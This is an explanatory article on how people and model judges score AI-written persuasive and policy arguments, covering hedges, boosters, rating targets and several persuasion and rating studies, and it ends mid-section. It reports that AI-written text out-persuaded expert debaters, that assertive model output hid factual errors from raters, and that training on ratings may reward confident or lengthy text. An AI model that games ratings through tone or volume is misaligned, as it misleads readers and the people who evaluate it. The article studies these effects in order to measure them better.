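# How human raters score AI-written persuasive and policy arguments, including hedged claims

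## What is being scored, and the terms used

Language models now write a good deal of argumentative text, such as essays for and against a policy or objections to a philosophical claim. Developers and researchers ask crowd workers and subject experts to score how good or convincing this text is. The scores depend partly on the reasons a text gives and partly on its wording.

Take a short argument of the kind a model produces when someone asks for the case against a tax rise in an imaginary city. The plain version reads:

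> The city should not raise its payroll tax. Firms will leave for neighbouring towns, where office rents are lower and the tax does not apply. When the city last raised the tax, employment in its business district fell over the next two years. Fewer jobs mean less revenue, so the increase will not pay for the new bus service.

A hedged version:

> The city should probably not raise its payroll tax. Some firms may leave for neighbouring towns, where office rents are lower and the tax does not apply. When the city last raised the tax, employment in its business district fell over the next two years. I think fewer jobs could mean less revenue, so the increase might not pay for the new bus service.

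And a boosted one:

> The city should certainly not raise its payroll tax. Firms will undoubtedly leave for neighbouring towns, where office rents are lower and the tax does not apply. When the city last raised the tax, employment in its business district fell over the next two years. Fewer jobs clearly mean less revenue, so the increase will definitely not pay for the new bus service.

The evidence is the same in every version: offices are cheaper next door, there is no tax there, and employment fell after the last increase. A rater normally sees only one version and doesn't know the others exist. She may have to rate how convincing it is from 1 to 5, say whether it changed her mind, or estimate how likely firms are to leave. A hedge can matter for one of these questions and not for another.

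In IBM-ArgQ, a widely used collection of arguments, raters answered a single yes-or-no question about each argument. They were told to disregard their own opinion and say whether they would recommend the argument, as it stood, to a friend preparing a speech on that side. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) reproduces the question. Between 15 and 17 crowd workers rated each argument, and its score is the share who said yes, so an argument that 12 of 16 raters would recommend gets 0.75. Debate-club members and audience members wrote the arguments, none longer than 36 words. Quensel and colleagues point out that raters each apply their own idea of a good argument, and that nobody can tell from the average which features they had in mind.

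Raters score one text at a time in pointwise rating and pick the better of two texts in pairwise rating. The *Webis Argument Quality Corpus 2020 (Webis-ArgQuality-20)* (2020) contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, with scores inferred from about 42,000 pairwise judgments, or about 66 per argument on average. The format matters when arguments differ only in wording. A rater who sees the plain and boosted tax arguments side by side will probably notice that only the adverbs differ, while a rater who sees only the boosted one has no other version to compare it with.

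### Who collects the scores

Developers collect human ratings to train models. Usually, a rater reads two replies to the same request and picks one, and the developer trains a second model to predict such choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce text that the second model scores highly. This also reinforces any preferences the raters have that are unrelated to the reasons in an argument. If they pick "undoubtedly" over "probably" when the evidence is the same, training will favour "undoubtedly".

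A language model now often gives the score instead of a human rater. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, describes these model judges as stand-ins for human judgment in both training and grading frontier models, and reports that teams usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with examples vetted by experts. A flaw in the human scores can therefore carry over to the model's scores, even when no human rates the final output.

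Researchers who study persuasion want to know whether a text changes minds, and some can observe this without asking for a rating. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, a user states a view, other people argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any reply that persuaded them. Quensel and colleagues analysed 11,567 comments posted there between 2013 and 2015, including both replies that earned a delta and replies to the same user that did not. A delta records one reader's change of mind during a conversation, which Quensel and colleagues call persuasiveness, while the IBM score records what a crowd would recommend to a friend, which they call quality. They warn that the two collections, both written by people, also differ in text length, setting and much else, so a contrast between them can't be attributed to that distinction alone.

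A developer can check a model's arithmetic against the right answer, but can't do the same when the question is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if its true answer is out of reach and no method for settling it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. They assume that an argument about such a question is easier to judge than the answer itself. They collected positions (texts that state or argue for a view) and critiques (texts that argue against them), and experts scored each critique by hand on seven scales from 0 to 1. Scoring a short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes. Models wrote 478 of the 951 rated critiques, which makes the dataset one of the closer matches to the problem of scoring AI-written arguments.

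One position in the set is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the opening premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, one of the stronger language models of 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They agreed closely on both critiques, even though philosophers still argue about "is" and "ought". They were much further apart on some other critiques.

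Scores like these are then used to evaluate models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results on a later and larger version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's result is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on 747 critiques. The model read each position and critique along with a condensed rubric (the written instructions that define the scores), returned seven numbers, and was penalised according to how far they were from a human rater's. Both tests treat the human score as correct, so a model that recognises a confident critique as empty will do worse on it if the human rater did not.

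### Hedges, boosters and evaluative wording

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or the writer's commitment to it, such as "may", "probably" or "in some cases". A booster, such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly", raises the stated certainty of a claim. The University of Vermont's student handout *Stance Taking and Reporting Verbs* shows how changing both the reporting verb and the modal verb can turn a hedged claim into a boosted one. In the hedged version, scientists are "suggesting" that almond production "may endanger" bees and butterflies. In the boosted version, they are "demonstrating" that it "will endanger" them.

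The handout treats "will" as part of the boosting, but in the plain tax argument, "Firms will leave" is the ordinary English way to make a prediction. Every sentence conveys some degree of confidence, so anyone who writes "plain" versions for an experiment has to choose a baseline, and two research teams can choose different ones.

Evaluative words such as "crucial", "reckless", "significant" and "reasonable" express a judgment as well as a description. If the tax argument opened with "The city should drop this reckless increase", the word "reckless" would add a judgment that none of the later sentences directly defends, and the rater would have to decide whether to score that too. Evaluation is separate from certainty. "The increase may be reckless" hedges an evaluative claim, and "the rate is definitely 2%" boosts a descriptive one.

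Hedges can change what a sentence claims or lower the writer's commitment to it. Linguists call the first kind approximators, such as "sort of", and the second kind shields, such as "I think". If 30 firms out of 2,000 leave, "some firms will leave" is true, but "firms will leave", read as a claim about firms in general, looks false. "I think firms will leave" makes the same prediction as "firms will leave", with less commitment.

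The hedge on content should raise a rater's score for the claim's plausibility, since less has to happen for it to be true. It should also lower her score for the argument's strength, because the conclusion about the bus service depends on the city's revenue falling, and 30 departures might not reduce it much. "I think" gives a rater who had put the chance of an exodus at 60% little reason to change her estimate, unless she treats the writer's confidence as evidence. That can be sensible with a trusted expert, but it is harder to justify with a language model whose expressed confidence she has never checked.

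"May" is ambiguous. "Firms may leave" can mean that departures are possible, which is almost always true, or that the writer predicts departures but isn't sure. Two raters who read it differently will give different plausibility scores even if they agree about the economy.

Large studies tend to group these uses together. Quensel and colleagues define hedging broadly, to include both the degree of certainty ("likely") and the speaker's commitment ("according to"). They counted hedges by matching words against a list, with some syntax rules for ambiguous cases. This method scales to thousands of texts, but it also counts some words that aren't hedges. In one of their examples, a fan of youth sports writes "I don't know where I'd be without these sports", and "don't know" counts as a hedge, although the writer is expressing gratitude rather than doubt. In another, "should" counts as a hedge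 in a sentence about having a right to refuse a flu vaccine.

Other researchers use "hedging" more broadly still. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model judge rates political responses for "opposing perspectives", which covers qualifications, caveats, expressions of uncertainty and the straightforward presentation of opposing views. *Jagged Judges* reuses the test and prints the rubric, which calls all of this hedging. On its five-point scale, a 1 is a direct argument with no opposing viewpoint or caveat, and a 5 is a response so full of competing perspectives that its position is hard to make out. Adding the sentence "Supporters reply that better buses would bring in workers" to the plain tax argument makes it somewhat hedged under this rubric, even though the sentence adds no hedge words. A response that weighs trade-offs at length would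 score even higher.

Anthropic reports that 46% of Claude Opus 4.1's responses acknowledged opposing views. This figure doesn't count hedging words such as "may" and "probably", so it can't be compared with a word count like that of Quensel and colleagues. The distinction also matters for how raters score, because a counterargument gives the reader a new consideration to weigh and "probably" does not. A reader who changes her score because of a counterargument may therefore be responding to reasons.

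### Scatter and bias

Raters' errors can be random or biased. Random errors have no consistent direction, as when one rater is tired and marks low while another is feeling generous and marks high. Four experts who scored a critique of approval voting for Cooper and colleagues gave it overall marks of 0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29. Small gaps like these look like random error, and the average is a sensible summary. A bias is an error that raters share, for instance if most of them give a text a higher mark because it is written in a confident tone.

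Suppose the boosted tax argument deserves 60 out of 100 on its reasons. A rater's score is *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the deserved 60, *b* is the bias all raters share and *e* is the rater's own random error. Say the boosters add 8 points to every rater's score, and the random errors have a standard deviation of 15. If the raters work independently, the standard deviation of the random part of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, to 7.5 points with four raters and 1.5 with a hundred. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias, so a hundred raters will produce an average very close to 68 instead of 60, with a narrow margin of error.

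If a lenient panel adds 8 points to every text, this shared error doesn't change the ranking. If it adds the 8 points only to texts with boosters, a weak argument can overtake a better one. Errors can also be systematic within a person and still cancel across a panel. A supporter of the tax may mark the argument down about as much as an opponent marks it up, so the average could be accurate if the panel has equal numbers of each. If one side outnumbers the other, the average will be skewed, and recruiting more people from the same pool will not help.

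Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Anthropic found that two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar evaluation. The models were more consistent, as the company says, but two judges that both overrate a certain phrasing will also agree with each other. The usual reliability coefficients measure only how far raters agree, so a shared mistake can raise them as much as shared good judgment.

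To find a wording bias, a researcher needs versions of an argument that give the same reasons in different words, like the three tax arguments, and a separate group of raters for each version. If the boosted text averages 68 and the plain one 60, the wording caused the difference, apart from any remaining scatter. Whether those 8 points are an error depends on the question the raters answered. The 68 is too high as a score for how well the reasons support the conclusion, but it may be accurate as a record of how far the text moved its readers.

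## Deciding what the score should measure

Before recruiting raters, a researcher has to decide what the number will stand for. Most studies of persuasive text use one of four targets. As questions about the plain tax argument, they look like this:

| Target | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | "How far do you agree that the city should not raise its payroll tax?", before and after reading | 0 to 100 |
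| Rated persuasiveness | "How convincing is this argument?" | 1 to 5 |
| Argument quality | "Whatever you think of the tax, how well do these reasons support the conclusion?" | 1 to 5 |
| Plausibility | "How likely is it that firms will leave if the tax goes up?" | 0 to 100% |

Measured change is the only score that records how the text affected its readers. The question doesn't mention the argument, so readers don't have to judge it, but their answers also can't show whether they changed their views for good reasons. A reader misled by a false statistic counts the same as one who followed the reasoning.

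Persuasiveness ratings are easier to collect, because one person can score dozens of texts without changing her mind about anything. But the word "convincing" doesn't specify who should be convinced. An opponent of a tax can give an argument for it a high score without changing his mind, and a supporter can give it a high score because she expects it to persuade her neighbours. Some researchers name the audience in the question. In *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, an experiment on messages about COVID-19 vaccines for children, one item asked whether a quote would be effective in encouraging parents to vaccinate, which required raters to predict other people's reactions.

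A score for argument quality doesn't measure how the argument affects its audience. A rater who favours the tax can still give a high mark to an argument against it. A high mark also doesn't show that the conclusion is true, since employment may have fallen after the last increase because of a recession that the text doesn't mention and the rater doesn't know about.

Plausibility is a property of the claim rather than the text, so the claim that firms will leave may be plausible even if the argument for it is poor. Plausibility is also the only rating in the table that can be checked against later events, at least when the claim is a prediction.

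Researchers sometimes combine several qualities into one score. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, the effectiveness score is the average of eight seven-point items. Raters judge whether the message is persuasive, effective, convincing and compelling on four items, and whether it is reasonable, logical, rational and true to life on the other four. Answers tended to rise and fall together (internal consistency was 0.91), which is the usual justification for averaging them. But a message rated 7 on the first four items and 3 on the other four gets the same score as a message rated 5 on all eight, and anyone studying confident wording would want to tell the two apart.

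### Measuring a change of mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent test of AI persuasion, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In its three studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance on three items from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that argued for the stance, and then answered the same items again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

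People who answer a question twice may change their answer for reasons unrelated to the argument, so the team also had a control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The effect is the difference in final agreement between the groups, after adjusting for their initial agreement. If people who read the tax argument ended at 60 and a control group that started at the same level ended at 52, the effect would be 8 points.

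Ordinary crowd workers moved people 4.7 points relative to the control group. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, moved them 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

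Older comparisons did not find such a gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared model-written messages with human-written ones and found an average difference close to zero (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied a good deal between studies, more than chance would explain. An effect measured with one text, audience and setting may therefore not carry over when any of them changes.

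The result also depends on when the researcher measures it. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human effect was no longer detectable. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a study of votes or donations can't safely rely on an agreement scale alone.

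These results are weak evidence of whether the arguments were sound. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, so they could hardly tell the difference. A developer who trained a model on measured change alone could end up rewarding it for how many claims it makes.

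### Whether ratings predict the change

Measuring change requires many readers, especially when the texts differ only in wording. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether a message tells a story or mentions the other side. The average effect of a typical choice was a correlation of about 0.10. By the standard power calculation, an experiment needs about 780 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, whereas IBM-ArgQ used 15 to 17 raters per argument. The effects also varied so much between studies that, for a typical choice, a new study could plausibly find an effect in either direction.

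This is why many researchers ask for ratings instead. *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the literature on the persuasiveness of language models concerns perceived persuasiveness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted advertisements, summarizes the dispute over whether such ratings can stand in for a measured change. Some studies have found that people who rate a message as more persuasive are also more affected by it. Critics reply that this finding compares people, so it doesn't follow that the higher-rated of two messages has the larger effect.

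An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 people read the plain tax argument. Half rate it 3 and move 4 points, and half rate it 5 and move 8. Another 100 read the boosted version. Of these, 25 rate it 3 and move 2 points, and 75 rate it 5 and move 6. Within each group, a higher rating goes with a bigger change. Yet the boosted version has a higher average rating (4.5 against 4.0) and a smaller average effect (5 points against 6), so a researcher who picked the text with the better rating would pick the less persuasive one.

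It is less clear how often this happens with real messages. The study of targeted advertisements supports the defenders of ratings and cites a longitudinal, randomised study by Ma and colleagues. In that study, vaping-prevention ads that people initially found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

*Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* reports more mixed results. The researchers showed three groups of smokers a message written for their group and two that were not, then collected ratings and intentions to quit. In one group, the messages did not differ on either measure. In another, the targeted message did worse on both. In the third, smokers rated the targeted message as more effective, but their intentions to quit did not differ detectably. The rating advantage was small (it explained about 2% of the variance),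 so the study may have been unable to detect a matching effect on intentions.

Both examples concern health messages, which ask people to do something about their own lives. Policy arguments from a language model may work differently. In the AI persuasion experiment, when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points and participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100. That is what we would expect if ratings track persuasion, but participants gave those ratings after the conversation, when some had already changed their minds. In the donation study, participants rated the AI above the fundraisers on everything from its facts to how enjoyable it was to talk to, and the team suggests that some of this may reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A rating that follows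 from persuasion is weaker evidence than one that predicts it, so it would be better to have one group rate the texts and to measure attitude change in another.

### Pleasing a crowd and winning a debate

Rated persuasiveness can also differ from success under the rules of argument. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 debaters by both measures. Thirteen were computer science undergraduates. The other nine were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three setups: on its own, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up examples from a database of political arguments.

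They held 192 written debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Software labeled each sentence as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why, or giving a reason, and kept a list of each side's commitments. A debater won when the opponent accepted the debater's opening claim or withdrew their own. Debates that ran too long counted as draws.

Crowd workers then read pairs of four-turn debate excerpts. In both excerpts, the speaker being judged, Speaker A, argued from the same political side. The workers answered the question "Based only on the debate transcripts, which Speaker A presented the more persuasive arguments?" Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, for 9,702 judgments in all.

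The team turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength θ and sets the chance that debater *i* beats debater *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

The crowd ranked all nine AI versions above all thirteen humans. In the formal ranking, a student whom the crowd had placed 15th came first, and humans took five of the top ten places. (Robinson and colleagues write six, but the ranking they print has five.) The crowd's favourite human, whom it had placed 10th, came 20th in the formal ranking. Across the two rankings, 38% of pairs of debaters were in opposite orders; about half would be if the rankings were unrelated.

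The lookup system produced the most telling result. The versions with agents and lookup ranked higher with the crowd than the plain models did, and lower in the formal ranking, for all three models:

| Model | Crowd rank, plain | Crowd rank, with agents and lookup | Formal rank, plain | Formal rank, with agents and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
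| Mistral Medium | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polish is not a reliable sign of logical soundness. Their results clearly show that the crowd's preference did not predict who would win, but the formal ranking is a doubtful measure of soundness. It counts concessions, and each model judged for itself whether it had conceded. A stubborn debater with bad arguments could therefore beat an honest one that admitted a fair point. Mistral's plain version, second in the formal ranking, never faced a human. The crowd also saw only excerpts, while the formal result came from the whole debate. With 22 debaters, one topic and no significance tests, the exact ranks deserve little weight.

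So the study doesn't show that the students gave better reasons than the models. That would have required rating argument quality directly, as the experts did for Cooper and colleagues.

### What raters reward and what turns out to be right

Forecasting offers a firmer standard, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave a probability for each event and often a written rationale, so all of the text is human-written. In the last season, other forecasters read some of the rationales, without the probabilities attached, and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The scale referred to a checklist of good forecasting habits, such as looking for comparable past cases. After exclusions, the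 study had 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

The team scored each forecast by its squared error. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens has an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the median of the eleven preceding forecasts was 60%, its error is 0.16, so the forecaster's error is 0.12 lower than the median's.

Average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with this measure of accuracy, but 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although longer rationales did not come with better forecasts. Raters also liked rationales full of facts. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast after controlling for length and 49 other features of the text.

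The correlation of 0.07 looks worse than it is because a single outcome is a noisy test of a forecast. An event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten. Even a forecaster's record in the previous season had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over all the rated rationales of each of 141 regular forecasters, the correlation between ratings and accuracy rose to 0.40. The ratings also helped somewhat in identifying the worst rationales, but among the middling and good ones, they were unrelated to accuracy.

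GPT-4o did better when the team had it score each rationale for sixty patterns of reasoning and combined the scores into one weighted score, which had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same rationales. The comparison is a little unfair to the human raters, because the team had chosen the weights to predict accuracy in earlier seasons, while the raters were asked about usefulness.

In a second dataset, with 42,809 rationales from a different study, raters rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecast. These ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly above the 0.16 for GPT-4o's combined score. The improvement could have come from asking about the forecast instead of a checklist, or from differences in the topics, the raters or the format of the forecasts.

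The effect of length is probably the most worrying part for someone scoring AI-written arguments, because models easily produce long, fact-filled text. If raters of policy arguments share the forecasters' preference for such text, they will give it high marks for quality whether or not its conclusions are good.

### Arguments change how plausible a claim looks

Asking raters how likely a claim is, instead of asking them to score the argument, works only if they haven't just read a case for or against the claim. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write up to two sentences for and against every answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The case for it is that bedrooms are private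 and quiet, and the case against it is that many people share one.

Raters scored each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Five people rated each answer with the favourable reasons, five with the unfavourable ones and five with both, for a total of 3,000 judgments. Ratings without any reasons came from an earlier study.

Unfavourable reasons lowered the average for correct answers by more than a full point, and for wrong answers by about half a point. Favourable reasons raised the average for wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered it for correct answers, by 0.26 in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a sign that it is less than obvious. For example, a long explanation of why a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio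 may make the reader doubt that it is.

That explanation is attractive but untested. The new raters may also have used the scale slightly differently from those in the earlier study. Comparing ratings given with favourable and unfavourable reasons avoids this problem, because both sets come from the new study. They differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, for both correct and wrong answers. That is a large shift for everyday questions on which the raters needed no help. The model that wrote the reasons was instructed to argue its side "no matter what", and it described circumstances that might hold without giving any new evidence about the situation.

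A plausibility score collected after the argument mixes the rater's prior view of the claim with the argument's effect on her. A researcher can separate the two by asking her to rate the claim both before and after she reads the argument. Without a control group, though, some of the difference between the ratings may come from asking twice.

### Choosing from the use

The choice should follow from what somebody will do with the score. The researcher can ask which decision would come out differently if the number were higher, and then put the question behind that decision to the rater:

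- If the decision depends on what a text will do to an audience, as when a developer tests whether a model could sway voters, measure the change against a control group. If the concern is how people will act, measure an action, and measure again some months later if the effect has to last.
- If someone has to pick a handful of drafts out of hundreds for such an experiment, rated persuasiveness will do, provided that the question names the audience. It shouldn't be the final result.
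- If the score will train a model to argue well, or grade its policy advice, use argument quality and tell raters to set their own view of the conclusion aside. A reward for "convincing" text may well teach the model to please a crowd.
- If someone has to decide whether to believe a claim, ask for its plausibility before the rater sees any argument, and compare the answers with what happened wherever that is possible.

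A study that needs two of these should ask two questions and report two numbers, partly because a hedge can raise a text's score on one target and lower it on another. A campaign that wants to print the tax argument on leaflets needs the measured change, while the city's finance office needs to know how well the reasons support the conclusion and how likely firms are to leave.

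## What hedges and confident wording do to scores

The hedged tax argument differs from the plain one in its use of "probably", "some", "may", "I think", "could" and "might". Researchers have used two methods to study how such words affect scores. Some count the hedges in thousands of existing arguments and check whether texts with more of them score higher or lower. Others vary the wording of an argument and compare how people respond to each version.

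Counting hedges works on real arguments, but it can't separate a hedge's effect from that of the rest of the text. Experiments come closer. However, the experiments on model-written text described below used how-to answers, moral verdicts and puzzle moves, so applying their results to policy arguments takes some guesswork.

### Counting hedges in real arguments

Quensel and colleagues counted hedges in the 5,300 debate arguments of IBM-ArgQ and in their set of ChangeMyView comments. Their word list combines several published ones, made for places like internet forums, and includes abbreviations such as "AFAIK" (as far as I know). "Pretty" counts as a hedge in "pretty certain" but not in "a pretty cat". They counted the hedges in each text's first sentence, last sentence and full text, and also divided each count by the text's length.

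They then tested how well each measure predicted the score. In IBM-ArgQ, each additional hedge was associated with a score 0.011 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 raters, one recommendation is worth 0.0625, so an argument of at most 36 words would need nearly six more hedges to lose one.

On ChangeMyView, a comment either earns a delta or doesn't, so the team used logistic regression, which works with odds. Each additional hedge was associated with 1.030 times the odds of a delta. Half the comments in the dataset earned a delta. From that 50% baseline, one more hedge corresponds to a 50.7% chance, and ten more correspond to 57%.

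Both results are highly statistically significant, but significance is easy to reach with thousands of texts. Quensel and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty suggests a lack of rhetorical skill in formal debate but strengthens an argument in a personal exchange.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because longer comments contain more of every kind of word and none of the regressions controls for length. A 100-word comment might have 3 hedges, for example, and a 400-word comment 12. If longer comments win more deltas because they give more reasons, the hedge count will predict deltas even if hedges have no effect.

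When Quensel and colleagues divided the number of hedges by comment length, the ChangeMyView result changed direction. Each additional hedge per 100 words was associated with about 2% lower odds of a delta (p = 0.018). They report this figure in the paper's appendix but don't discuss it in their conclusions. It removes most of the support for the claim that hedges help persuasion, but it isn't good evidence that they hurt it, since long and short comments may differ in how densely they hedge for many reasons.

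The IBM-ArgQ result holds up better. Those arguments are all short, and both the count and the density of hedges went with lower scores.

Even there, hedges explain very little of the variation in scores. The hedge count accounts for about 0.3% of it in IBM-ArgQ, and the fullest model, which also used emotions and storytelling, accounts for 4%. On ChangeMyView, a similar measure is about 1% for hedges and 1.4% for the fullest model. Quensel and colleagues attribute this partly to factors they left out, such as topic and readers' prior beliefs. One of their examples, an argument that gambling "can be addictive", got a perfect score although "can" counted as a hedge. Another argument, that fossil fuels are "bad for the country", contained no hedge and scored 0.18, probably because the rest of it was barely grammatical.

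Counting mistakes also make the estimates less certain. If the word list wrongly flags words such as "should" more or less at random, the measured association will usually be weaker than the real one.

A hedge may also mean different things in the two collections. Contributors to IBM-ArgQ first saw a professional example and were told to keep their arguments impersonal, so "I think" would stand out. On ChangeMyView, people reply to someone who has explained their own view at length, and moderators remove uncivil comments. A writer who hedges may also check facts, or may have little to say. A language model, by contrast, may hedge because of its training or instructions.

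### Assertive answers from language models

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects ratings of model output. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Some prompts included a style instruction that the raters couldn't see, and others had none. One style instruction told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Two more asked for simple or complex language.

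This produced 1,500 texts. One group of crowd workers scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked which kinds of errors each text contained. A third rated how assertive and how complex the texts were. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 texts themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.

The table shows the share of texts in which each group found an error, leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer:

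| Instruction on tone | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misstated the request, crowd | Misstated the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd found fewer factual errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. The crowd also missed more cases in which an assertive text misstated something in the request, such as a detail of the news story it was summarising.

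The researchers' figures are based on few texts. The 300 texts were spread over five kinds of instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% come to roughly 6 and 14 texts. The researchers also admit that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. The crowd's figures cover many more texts, so the claim that raters report fewer errors in assertive text is safer than any estimate of how many errors they miss.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. A low score for that answer would be weak evidence about hedging, because the model also didn't answer the question.

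Assertive texts also tended to get higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. But the third group was asked, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" Someone who liked a text could easily have called it persuasive, so part of the correlation may arise because both ratings reflected how much the rater liked the text.

Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive. It can only be preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

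### Confident wording and missed errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed the wording more carefully, taking explanations a model had written for moral verdicts and swapping only the words that express certainty. The hedged versions used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", and the confident ones used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". The neutral versions also contained hedges, but milder ones such as "likely" and "suggests".

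Each of 800 crowd workers saw one image with a short scenario, a step-by-step explanation and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

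Raters reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. The difference between confident and neutral wording was statistically significant. Agreement and trust hardly changed. On a seven-point scale, average agreement ranged from 3.70 to 3.85 across the three wordings, and average trust from 2.56 to 2.70.

The error rates seem to include the sound explanations, although the paper describes them as averages over the flawed ones. Participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 16% of the sound ones, and only a mixture of the two gives figures as low as 41% to 50%. Some of the drop under confident wording could come from people reporting fewer errors in sound explanations, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues also compared the wordings separately for each kind of error, and confident wording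 had its clearest effect on missing steps. So at least some of the drop probably came from people missing real errors.

Missing steps matter a good deal in arguments. The tax argument includes the fall in employment after the last increase, but no reason to think that the increase caused it. A rater has to notice this gap herself. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot in the experiment, where participants caught only 39% of them. They were also the most common errors that Park and colleagues found in explanations from six models.

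The study doesn't rule out an effect of tone on agreement. Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict more than those who reported one (4.08 against 3.30). Even if missing the error caused that whole gap, average agreement would rise by only 0.08 points if confident wording made 10 more readers in every 100 miss it. The study couldn't have detected that change, because its averages are uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. Participants also had to look for errors before giving their opinion of the verdict, and people who aren't prompted to do that may rely more on tone.

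### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Confident wording is a problem only when the confidence is misplaced, and a hedge helps only where the text is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle rather than with arguments. The puzzle's advantage over most arguments was that every answer was either right or wrong.

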